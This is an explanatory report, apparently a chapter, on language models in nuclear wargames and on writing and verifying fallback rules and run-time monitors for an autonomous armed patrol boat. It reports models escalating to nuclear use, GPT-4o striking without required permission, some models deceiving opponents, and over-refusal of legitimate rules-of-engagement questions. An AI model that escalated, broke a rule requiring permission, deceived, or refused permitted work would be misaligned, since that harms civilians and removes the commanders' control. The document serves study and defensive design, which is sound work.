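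All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none showed a clear tendency to de-escalate. Developers had trained four of them to follow instructions and avoid harm. Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21 per cent of these four models' actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports far more nuclear use by newer models. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached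 threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower option, which an accident built into the game raised to all-out war.

No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear move. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

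A much larger study found that models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios, 76 of them crises in which a real nuclear-armed country had to decide how far to escalate. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models chose from five options, and each model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. They threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

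The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's games, in which players could lose, faced an opponent who escalated in return, and could choose from several kinds of nuclear action. A real crisis also consists of many decisions against an opponent, so a low rate on single questions is weak reassurance.

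### Deadlines, instructions and wording

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons much more often when there was a deadline. In the nine games with no stated deadline, it used them in 17 per cent of those it played and never won. In the 12 games with a deadline, it used them in every game it played and won three-quarters of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Still, an adviser that seems cautious in an unhurried test may recommend something quite different when its user has ten minutes, and automatic return fire would give leaders less time.

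Instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the score by 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

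The de-escalation instruction also cut nuclear actions to zero, but the rate was already low, at 0.08 per country per game, or about six actions per ten games. Some escalation still occurred under every setting. The remedy depends on the user wanting de-escalation, and a user who wants to win could just as easily write the opposite instruction.

An outright prohibition is not fully reliable either. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. In a war scenario with a rule that required permission to strike, GPT-4o still struck in up to eight of 1,000 runs for each type of violation counted. That rate is very high for a weapon, which is a good reason to enforce any ban on escalatory force with a lock outside the model.

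Small changes of wording can matter as much as explicit rules, in ways that people drafting a staff procedure may not expect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a board game in which one country had nuclear weapons and its opponent could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win. Across models and conditions, launch rates ran from 0 to 100 per cent. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with the English prompt and in none with the Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 per cent.

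Other variations changed the answers less. In Jensen and colleagues' study, adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by at most eight percentage points. The country being advised mattered more. Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap between countries may reflect differences in doctrine, since models advising China often cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

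Most of these experiments lack a human comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But no real nuclear crisis has had a game's rules for winning. Touchent presented the question of a nuclear strike as an academic game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests the effect of time horizons and communication, does not claim that models mirror human leaders or states. Specialists writing in War on the Rocks want researchers to calibrate AI players before anyone relies on the results.

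### What the games mean for a boat

Given the same sensor readings and settings, a conventional program that returns fire only at fast, low objects will do the same thing every time. Language models playing presidents are less consistent. In Jensen and colleagues' simulated crises, the models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of questions, and on 24 per cent they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A deadline or a change of language will not make the boat's gun more aggressive. The program can misread its sensors, and an enemy can learn its rule, but the games with language models do not test for either.

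The games are more relevant to the people and programs around the boat. A staff officer might ask a model to suggest the boat's settings for a tense week in the strait, or to summarise an incident and list possible responses. If the model leans towards escalation, the boat will follow the resulting settings exactly. If a navy put a language model in charge of the boat, the boat's own decisions would become inconsistent too, and the games would be much more direct evidence.

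The accidents in Payne's games are also relevant to a simple gun. The game had a small chance of replacing a player's move with a more violent one, and only that player knew when it had. This happened in 86 per cent of matches. Some models used the opponent's mistaken impression to their advantage, for instance by trying to look more reckless than they were. If the patrol boat fires by mistake, the other side will likewise see only the shot. To explain credibly that it was an accident, the boat's owners will need a working line to the other command and records from the boat that the other side has some reason to believe.

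## Writing the fallback rule for a machine

A conventional program follows its settings exactly, so a navy that writes its boat's settings badly will get the same bad result every time. Rules of engagement are prose for trained readers, but an engineer needs a specification, a statement of required behaviour exact enough to build and test against. No armed force appears to have published one for a weapon under attack. The methods for writing one come mostly from university research, much of it on care robots. The patrol boat's rules below are an invented example.

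### From an order to a specification

Suppose a commander orders the boat to fire only in self-defence. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for turning principles like this one into rules. Its example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home, but the steps also suit a boat.

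The developers first list what the machine can sense and do. The care robot can notice a person on the floor, check whether that person agrees to a call for help, and make the call. For each principle, the developers then pick a proxy, something the machine can detect that stands in for the principle. The user's agreement, for example, is a proxy for autonomy. Next they write rules that link a trigger to a response, check the rules against each other, build the machine and verify that it complies. Lawyers, ethicists and users help draft the rules. If no stable combination of abilities and rules emerges, Calinescu and colleagues want the developers to stop.

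For the boat, the order loses most of its meaning at the proxy step. An engineer might use a sensor that detects bullets hitting the hull as the proxy for a hostile act. The sensor would miss every shot that passed overhead, and it might react to driftwood. A camera that looks for muzzle flashes would catch more shots but might react to searchlights. No set of sensors will match the legal definition exactly, so the drafters should give the lawyers who have to approve the proxy a record of what it is and what it misses.

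### A table of conditions and actions

The simplest method is a table that pairs conditions with actions. A first rule set for the patrol boat uses five conditions:

- The link to the operator is up, degraded or down.
- The attacker is a missile, a drone or an armed boat.
- The boat has identified the attacker, or it has not.
- Civilians are near: yes, no or unknown.
- A crewed ship is in danger, or it is not.

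| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The link is up | Ask the operator before firing |
| 2 | The link is down | Go home without firing |
| 3 | A crewed ship is in danger | Fire at the attacker at once |
| 4 | Civilians are near | Do not fire |

Each rule depends on one condition and ignores the other four. The conditions combine into 108 situations, and the drafters still have to check the four rules against all of them.

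Rule writers also have to define every value a condition can take. The link might count as up if a complete, authenticated message has arrived in the last two seconds, as down after 15 seconds of silence, and as degraded in between. An "unknown" value is just as important, because without it the software would have to treat a camera blinded by smoke as evidence either that civilians are near or that they are not.

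A table's main advantage is that a lawyer or a captain can read it without learning to program. But a table doesn't keep track of past events, so the boat's action can't depend on whether the boat has already warned a craft unless somebody adds "warned" as a sixth condition.

### A diagram of states

A state diagram supplies the memory. Engineers draw each stage of an encounter as a box and each permitted change as an arrow, and the software can move only along the arrows. For a small craft that approaches while the link is up, the arrows might be:

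- **Watch to Hail**, when the craft comes within two miles.
- **Hail to Warn**, when it has not answered after 30 seconds and keeps coming.
- **Warn to Ask**, when it ignores the warning. The boat now asks its operator for permission to fire.
- **Ask to Fire**, when the operator approves.
- **Any stage to Watch**, when the craft turns away.

No arrow leads from Watch to Fire, so one alarming sensor reading cannot make the boat shoot at a fisherman it has never hailed. The order of the stages can also do harm. If a craft opens fire while the boat is still hailing it, the boat has to wait out the 30 seconds and issue a warning before it can ask for permission. The drafters therefore need to add an arrow from each earlier stage to Ask, for use when a craft has fired. When the boat faces several craft at once, each craft needs its own diagram, and two diagrams with five stages each already produce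 25 combinations of stages.

### Logic with obligations, bans and time

A logical formula can cover every moment of a mission in one line. Take the rule "whenever the link is down, never select a new target", which is close to the American clause of 2012. In temporal logic, the logic of statements about what happens over time, it becomes

□ (down → ¬select)

The box means "at every moment", the arrow "if … then", and the hook "not". A deadline fits in the same way:

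□ (down → ◇≤15 locked)

Whenever the link is down, the gun is locked at some point within the next 15 seconds. Engineers can check recordings of the boat's behaviour against such formulas, and can sometimes prove that its software obeys them. Writing the formulas also exposes vague words such as "new", which has to mean a target that the operator had not chosen before the link failed. The boat must therefore keep a list of approved targets for the first formula to work.

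*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) argues that temporal logic alone is a poor tool for reasoning about duties. A temporal formula can describe what the boat does but not what it ought to do. Once the boat has selected a new target, the formula is false and gives no guidance about what the boat should do next. Deontic logic adds symbols for "must" and "may", but *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that its standard form has many well-known paradoxes. In one of them, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. By the same reasoning, a boat with a duty to warn a craft also has a duty to warn it or sink it, which it could fulfil by sinking it. Logicians have proposed repaired versions, and Shea-Blymyer used one to derive undesirable consequences from safety rules that Intel had proposed for self-driving cars.

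Drafters who are not logicians can use a language called SLEEC (for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural"), which Calinescu and colleagues use for the care robot. It has a few fixed English words and an exact meaning underneath. Lawyers, ethicists and regulators have found it accessible, according to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025). Two rules for the patrol boat might read:

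- when LinkLost then LockGun within 15 seconds otherwise CutFiringPower
- when CraftApproaches then HailByRadio within 10 seconds unless radioJammed then UseLoudspeaker

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that "unless" introduces an exception and "otherwise" introduces a fallback. "Otherwise" is particularly useful here because it makes the drafter decide what happens if the fallback itself fails. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also gives each group of rules a scope, such as a hospital or night-time. A navy could use scopes to load one set of rules for peacetime and another for a war in which its command has declared a force hostile.

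### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is the best-known attempt to write rules of engagement into a weapon. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as the work that people generally credit as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin built the prototype at Georgia Tech with two colleagues and money from the US Army, and named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between a robot's ordinary control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes to fire, the governor works through these steps:

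1. It turns sensor data into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares the certainty of the identification with a threshold that people set before the mission. Below the threshold, the robot may not fire but can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. It checks every active prohibition, whether from the law of war or the rules of engagement. A single breach blocks the shot.
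4. It checks the obligations in the mission's rules of engagement. Unless at least one of them requires force, it blocks the shot.
5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would harm civilians least while still destroying the target. It blocks the shot if the expected harm is too great for a target of that importance.

If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions that a shot would break and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations that call for it, steps 3 and 4 amount to

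fire only if ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Rules for people often permit a unit to fire without requiring it to, but under the governor permission is not enough. A weapon with no obligations loaded can never fire, which makes holding fire the default. Commanders can switch individual rules on and off for a mission, but changing the stored law of war takes the permission of two people.

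Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the control software's attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

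These scenarios show that the logic runs, but the team designed them, invented the permitted levels of harm, and had the drone identify the enemy correctly in both. The whole design explicitly assumes accurate identification. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects to this assumption because fighters may not wear uniforms and even people struggle to tell them from civilians. The governor can also only stop a shot, so it would not have helped the crew of the Stark, who never tried to fire.

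Arkin later adapted the design to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. He told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers hand in a project like the weapon version and get "little or no feedback".

### Which rule wins

Rules that each look sensible can clash. Suppose the care robot finds its user on the floor, and the user refuses help. One rule then forbids the robot to call emergency support for four minutes. A minute later the smoke alarm goes off, and another rule requires a call within two minutes, so the robot cannot obey both. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Ranking the fire rule above the refusal would also work, and would protect the user in similar clashes that nobody has spotted.

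Drafters can rank rules by the order in which they write them. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, discuss a robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is also highly distressed. They argue that chains of "unless" are logically ambiguous and rewrite them as "if … then … else if". The machine follows the first line whose condition is met, so swapping two lines can reverse what it does. Arkin instead ranks rules by type, so a prohibition always overrides an obligation.

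Sometimes every option breaks a rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes an earlier project in which researchers proved that the software controlling an autonomous vehicle would then choose the "least unethical" plan available. This requires ranking the possible violations. For the patrol boat, someone would have to write down whether entering a neutral state's waters is worse than leaving a supply ship undefended, and commanders may not want to endorse the answer. The boat's four rules are numbered but not yet ranked.

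### Listing what the boat may do

Programmers, like people who draft rules for humans, have to choose between a permissive default and a restrictive one. Under a permissive default, the boat may do anything its list of bans leaves out. If the list covered only firing and entering foreign waters, the boat would still be allowed to ram a fishing boat or block a ferry's path.

If the rule lists permitted actions, the boat can do nothing else. For a boat out of contact, the list might include changing course and speed, laying smoke, playing a recorded warning, locking the gun and sailing to a holding point. If the drafters forget something, the navy loses a useful option, which is usually a smaller loss than an accident. The list is also short enough for a lawyer to consider each entry. The entries still need conditions, because smoke, for example, can block the view of a passing ferry's crew.

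Arkin's governor in effect uses a permitted list only for lethal force, because it allows a shot only when some obligation requires it. That is a reasonable compromise while an operator is watching. When the boat is out of contact and nobody can correct it, a permitted list for every action is safer.

### Why "proportionate" resists translation

To keep its response proportionate in self-defence, the boat would have to predict how much force would make the attackers stop, and no sensor measures that. A drafter can instead write a rule based on what the boat can measure, such as firing one two-second burst, waiting three seconds, and firing again only if the attacking craft is still shooting or approaching. Software can follow that rule, and an inquiry can check afterwards whether it did. But the pause may give a determined crew time to launch a missile, and the first burst may be more force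 than was needed to stop a frightened crew.

The test in the law of armed conflict is harder, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Arkin's team used a lookup table. Planners rated a target's importance from 1 to 5, and each rating set the maximum civilian harm allowed. A rating of 2 allowed only low harm, and a rating of 5 allowed any level of harm. The team called the values hypothetical. A real table could not allow unlimited harm for a target rated 5, because the law limits civilian harm however important the target is.

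Assadi and Inverardi think yes-or-no logic is too coarse for a phrase like "highly distressed", so they use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. Their care robot decides whether its user is dressed by adding up scores for garments. One sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) make 0.23, well short of the threshold of 0.8. The patrol boat could score hostile intent in the same way, with 0.4 for approaching fast and 0.4 for not answering a hail. A fisherman hurrying home with a broken radio would then reach the threshold. Scores let software combine weak evidence, but somebody still has to choose the numbers. The care robot's user can set her own threshold, whereas the people in the approaching craft have no say in the patrol boat's.

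"Imminent" and "when time and circumstances permit" raise the same difficulty. It is better to have people interpret such words. A commander can judge beforehand that shooting down fast, low objects over an empty sea will nearly always be proportionate, and give the boat only the narrower rule to shoot down such objects there.

### Language models that read the rules

A language model can take in the rules of engagement as prose, which seems to avoid the need to translate them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models' knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from about 81 to 95 per cent. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

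The multiple-choice format is a bigger limitation than the age of the models. One question asks how much force a unit may use against hostile intent, and the correct answer repeats the official wording on proportionate force. A model can pick that sentence out of three without being able to decide when a gun should stop firing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that military planning rarely has a single correct answer, and that few benchmarks test how models behave in such planning.

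Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused to answer questions about when troops may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety training. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure. A weapon's specification would have to define what happens when the model refuses. Treating a refusal as "hold fire" is sensible toward a small craft of unknown intent, but it leaves a ship undefended if the model is supposed to approve shots at incoming missiles.

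In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues let language models direct simulated drones and ground robots at a checkpoint with four gates. They wrote 30 rules, including ten rules of engagement. One bans lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another prevents operators from overriding the rules. Under the last, robots "default to defensive monitoring" when intent is unclear. In effect, this is a hold-fire rule that keeps the robots at their posts.

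When a command or an alert arrives, a search program picks the three rules whose wording most resembles it. The model receives those rules along with the robots' positions and battery levels, and must return a list of devices and commands. The same model, given different instructions, then evaluates the plan before the robots carry it out.

The test gave ten missions to four small models running on an ordinary computer without a cloud connection. Gemma-2B completed all ten, Mistral-7B nine, LLaMA-3.1-8B eight, and Qwen-2.5-7B only two. In one mission, some models obeyed an order to send everything to the east gate at once, even though it broke a rule that every gate must keep a guard. Average times ranged from 4.2 to 6.8 seconds. That is quick enough for a car approaching a gate, but a ship's gun may have only five seconds to hit a missile.

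Ten missions are very few, since a model that fails a quarter of the time would still complete all ten in about 6 per cent of such tests. The rules limited the robots to watching, blocking and warning, so no model had to decide whether to shoot. Nobody jammed the simulated links. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might insert malicious instructions or corrupt the stored rules. The judge is also the same model as the one it checks, so it probably has the same blind spots.

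The search step is the most worrying part for a fallback, because a default has to be in force all the time, and here it applies only if its wording happens to resemble the alert. In the worked example, an unknown vehicle approaches the west gate, and the search finds the rules on inspecting vehicles, verifying identity and protecting restricted zones. It does not find the rule on defensive monitoring, although nobody yet knows what the driver intends.

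Even when a rule reaches the model, the model may break it. "Prompts are not enforceable constraints", write Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) in *Assured Autonomy*. They argue that once an external checker is in place, the model only makes proposals, and the system's safety depends on whatever governs those proposals. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who wants generative AI banned from controlling any weapon until its errors are predictable. The simulated war in which GPT-4o sometimes struck without the required permission supports their argument. A language model could still help staff to draft the boat's rules, or summarise an encounter for the operator, while a conventional program controls whether the gun can fire.

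### Rules on a chip

That program can run on its own hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan become digital legal documents tied to a particular weapon. Planners write the plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that software can apply. Some of these rules go onto a chip inside the weapon before launch. The chip checks each action before the weapon takes it and blocks anything outside the plan, whether or not the link is up. When contact returns, the weapon sends back a record of what the chip allowed and blocked, and the system links each decision to the officer who approved the plan.

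The plan also fixes an area, a period and a set of target types, and the weapon loses its authority outside them. A commander and a legal officer might both have to approve the most serious kinds of engagement. If the link were down, neither could reply, so the weapon would presumably hold fire. An order cancelling the mission would also not arrive until the link was restored. Blycha and colleagues' worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, with four rules on its chip. They leave weapons to a later paper.

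They acknowledge that bad drafting can do more harm than it prevents, and that judging who is a civilian and what is proportionate stays with the commander and the legal officer. When the chip is out of contact, it works from the last information it received. They have not yet published a formal specification or measured results, though simulations are under way on a supercomputer. An Australian company, LexChip, has filed a provisional patent application for on-device legal enforcement.

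A chip is most reliable for rules that depend on things it can measure itself. With a clock and a receiver it could lock the patrol boat's gun after 15 seconds of silence, and the lock would hold even if an intruder had rewritten the boat's main software. But for Rule 4, the chip would depend on the boat's cameras and recognition software to tell whether civilians were near, and if those were wrong, it would enforce the rule on false information. Had such a chip guarded the Patriot battery in Kuwait, it would have received the label "anti-radiation missile" for the Tornado and allowed the launch.

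## Showing that a system will obey the rule

The admirals and lawyers who approve the patrol boat did not write its software, and most could not read it. Before they let it sail armed, they need assurance, meaning evidence and argument that it will behave as its specification requires. Some of that evidence can come before anyone builds the boat.

### Checking every state of a design

In model checking, engineers describe a simplified design as a set of states and the permitted moves between them. A program then visits every state the model can reach and checks it against a rule written as a formula, such as that the boat never selects a new target while its link is down. If a state breaks the rule, the program prints the moves that led to it.

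The diagram for one small craft has five stages, from Watch to Fire. The link can be up, degraded or down, the gun can be locked or unlocked, and the software stores whether the operator has approved a shot. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 states, which a laptop can check immediately. If the programmers forgot to erase the approval when a craft turns away, the boat could later fire without asking anyone. For example, the operator approves a shot, but the craft leaves and the boat goes back to watching. An hour later the craft returns and ignores a warning, and the boat fires on the old approval. A human tester would catch this error only by thinking of a craft that leaves and comes back, but a model checker tries every sequence.

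The number of possible system states grows fast with the number of craft, and ten craft, each with its own stage and approval, give 60 billion. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model, and the proof covers only what they kept. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes how a model checker found five errors in part of the software that would run NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without help from the ground. In 1999 the software froze in space because a neighbouring part, which nobody had checked in this way, contained the same kind of error.

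Trained models are harder to check. A camera model that distinguishes fishing boats from attack craft contains millions of learned numbers, and there is no formula for a fishing boat to check it against. In a proof, engineers can replace the model with a component that may give any answer at any moment. Anything they can still prove holds however wrong the model is. They can prove that the gun locks after 15 seconds of silence this way, but not that the boat never fires on a ferry.

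### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

A run-time monitor works aboard the finished boat. It is a simple, separately checked component that watches a complex one and overrides it when a limit is about to be broken. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Sha explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). On a patrol boat with orders to stay inside a two-mile box, it would work like this:

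1. A complex controller, which may include a trained model, proposes a course and speed.
2. The monitor calculates whether a second, much simpler controller could still stop the boat inside the box if the boat followed that proposal.
3. If so, the proposal goes through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over and stops the boat.

The monitor has to act well before the boundary. A boat moving at 15 metres a second that can slow by half a metre per second every second needs 225 metres to stop. If the switch to the simple controller takes a second, the boat travels another 15 metres, so the monitor must start the switch at least 240 metres from the boundary. Engineers need to prove only the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them, and can keep changing the complex part.

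The US Air Force has used this kind of protection to test AI pilots. In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights over California against an F-16 flown by a human, coming within 2,000 feet of it. The X-62A's flight-control system keeps experimental software separate from the ordinary F-16 controls and takes control back if the software exceeds preset limits. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme, says the safety pilots aboard never had to take over from the AI during the dogfights. It also says its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. They could hardly have worked that fast if every change had required a new proof for the whole aircraft.

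Crewed F-16s have carried a related system since 2014. It pulls up an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving several pilots who had passed out or become disoriented.

These are good results for limits on height, speed and distance, which an aircraft can measure. They are little evidence that a system will choose the right target, because the dogfights involved no live weapons and the AI knew who its opponent was. Simplex also needs a fallback that is safe in every circumstance. An aircraft can usually avoid the ground by climbing. On the patrol boat, locking the gun protects fishermen but endangers the supply ship when a missile is coming, so even with a monitor the navy must choose which danger to accept.

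### When the proof is right and the sensor is wrong

A proof about a monitor always depends on assumptions. It might show, for example, that the boat never leaves the box if its measured position is correct to within 50 metres. Engineers can allow for an error of that size by making the monitor intervene 50 metres sooner, but not for an enemy who shifts the boat's satellite position by two miles. The monitor would then calculate correctly from a false position and let the boat sail into a neutral port.

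Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known example of a protective system acting on bad data. Its software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019 that sensor was wrong, the software worked as specified, and two crashes killed 346 people. The usual remedy is a second, independent sensor, which helps with faults, but an enemy may be able to deceive both.

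Like rules on a chip, monitors are most dependable when they check things inside the boat, such as the number of rounds fired. If a rule depends on spotting civilians, the proof doesn't show the captain how often the cameras spot them.

### How much checking the software needs

Proof is expensive, so engineers have to decide which parts of the boat need it. Under the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, they must follow Military Standard 882E, the American armed forces' general method for finding and reducing hazards. The standard normally ranks a hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. For software, it replaces likelihood with how much control the software has over the hazard, because past accidents are a poor guide to whether a new program will fail.

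Where an accident could kill someone, the categories lead to the following work:

| What the software controls | Required level | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, and nothing can step in to prevent the accident | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| Acts alone, but an operator or independent mechanism has time to step in | 1 | Same |
| Issues a command that something else must complete, with independent safeguards | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
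| Supplies information to a person who decides | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | None |

Losing the link moves the boat's firing software from the second row to the first. The required work stays the same, because software that can kill without a person's approval was already at the top level. Adding an independent lock that must permit every shot might move the recognition software down to the third row. The lock itself would then need the top level of work, but it is small enough for engineers to analyse every line of its code.

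The standard's levels describe the work engineers do, not the quality of the resulting software. Engineers can complete every task and still miss a fault. Even the most demanding task, analysing the code, reveals little about a trained model, because the model's behaviour depends on learned numbers that nobody can read as instructions. The standard is also concerned with accidents, and a boat that never fires causes few of them. Operational testers have to judge whether the boat protects the supply ship.

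### What a clean test record proves

Testing covers the whole boat, including its cameras and trained models. But trials without a failure prove less than most people expect.

Suppose the boat fails in a share *p* of trials. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as their upper bound the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

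(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After 3,000 clean trials, the navy can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the boat fails once in 3,000 trials, the bound rises to about 1 in 630. Standard 882E suggests one in a million as the threshold for calling an accident "improbable", and showing a rate below that by testing alone would take about three million clean trials.

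The bound also applies only to the mixture of situations the testers used. Spread evenly over the 108 situations in the patrol boat's rules, 3,000 trials come to about 28 for each, and 28 trials without a failure support a bound of only about 1 in 10 on the failure rate in any one situation. If the boat failed one time in 20 in a particular situation, there would still be a 24 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 28 trials. A commander particularly needs to know how the boat will behave when a missile approaches while the link is down and a ferry is near, even though that situation may be rare.

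To support a claim that the boat fails no more than 1 in 1,000 times in each of the 108 situations, the navy would need about 324,000 trials without a failure. At half an hour each, these would take one boat more than 18 years of continuous running. A simulator could run them in days, but only with simulated cameras and waves. Testers can use it to look for problems in all 108 situations, then repeat a sample of the trials at sea to see whether the results match. If they differ, the simulated trials are much weaker evidence.

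Even a system with extensive experience can fail in a rare case. Dai and colleagues cite Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered more than 100 million miles by late 2025. That December, an American regulator disclosed a recall over software that could make the cars pass stopped school buses.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, but real trials often aren't. Suppose testers run their 3,000 trials over ten days, 300 a day, and the boat's failures depend entirely on the day's weather. They have in effect run only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 4.

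Testers can account for weather by spreading trials over a year, but they cannot sample battles this way because an enemy chooses the conditions of an attack. Suppose the boat's camera misses an approaching craft in one trial out of 2,000, and only when the craft comes out of a low sun. An opponent who discovers this weakness will attack out of a low sun every time, raising the failure rate to nearly 100 per cent. He can also watch how the boat reacts and change his approach, so the results of one encounter affect the next.

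The directive requires confidence that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In practice, that means hiring people to act as the enemy and giving them time and equipment to look for weaknesses, and permission to repeat whatever works. If they fail after three months, the navy has learned that a fairly skilled team could not beat the boat in that time. That is useful, but no formula turns it into the boat's failure rate against the next opponent.

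Dai and colleagues propose testing a decision rule against the worst case within a defined range of disturbances, rather than the average case. A navy could test, for example, whether the gun still locks on time under any pattern of jamming up to a certain strength. The result would hold even if an enemy chose the worst pattern, as long as the jamming stayed within that range. The range has to come from intelligence about the enemy's equipment, and the enemy may exceed it. Writing the range down at least lets a commander see when that happens.

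### Putting the argument in writing

An admiral who receives a proof, a hazard analysis and test reports still has to decide whether they justify sending the boat out. An assurance case is a document that sets out the argument that they do. It starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each one. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York in England developed Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used way of drawing such arguments. It puts claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence in boxes of different shapes, so a reader can see which claims lack support.

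Some York researchers also recommend a second argument alongside the first, about how far to trust the evidence and what is still unknown. A fragment for the patrol boat might contain:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The gun locks within 15 seconds of losing the link | Model checking, analysis of the lock's code, 3,000 clean trials | An enemy with stolen keys could pose as the operator |
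| Out of contact, the boat stays inside its box | Proof of the monitor, sea trials | False satellite positions |
| The boat fires automatically only at fast, low objects | Recorded radar tracks, trials with target drones | A light aircraft could meet the criteria |

The case is useful only to the extent that its last column states the doubts honestly. A commander who reads the doubt in the third row, for example, has a reason to switch off automatic fire on days with civilian flights, and can do so.

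York has extended the method to trained models. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process known as AMLAS. Developers decide what the model contributes to safety, turn that into requirements for the model, and justify their choice of data. They then train the model, have it verified on data that its developers have not used, and show that it still performs when installed. For the patrol boat's camera, the first stage would include working out what would happen if it missed a person in the water. A developer who skipped to the last stages might report 99 per cent accuracy on photographs of boats by daylight, which would not show how well the model performs during an attack at night.

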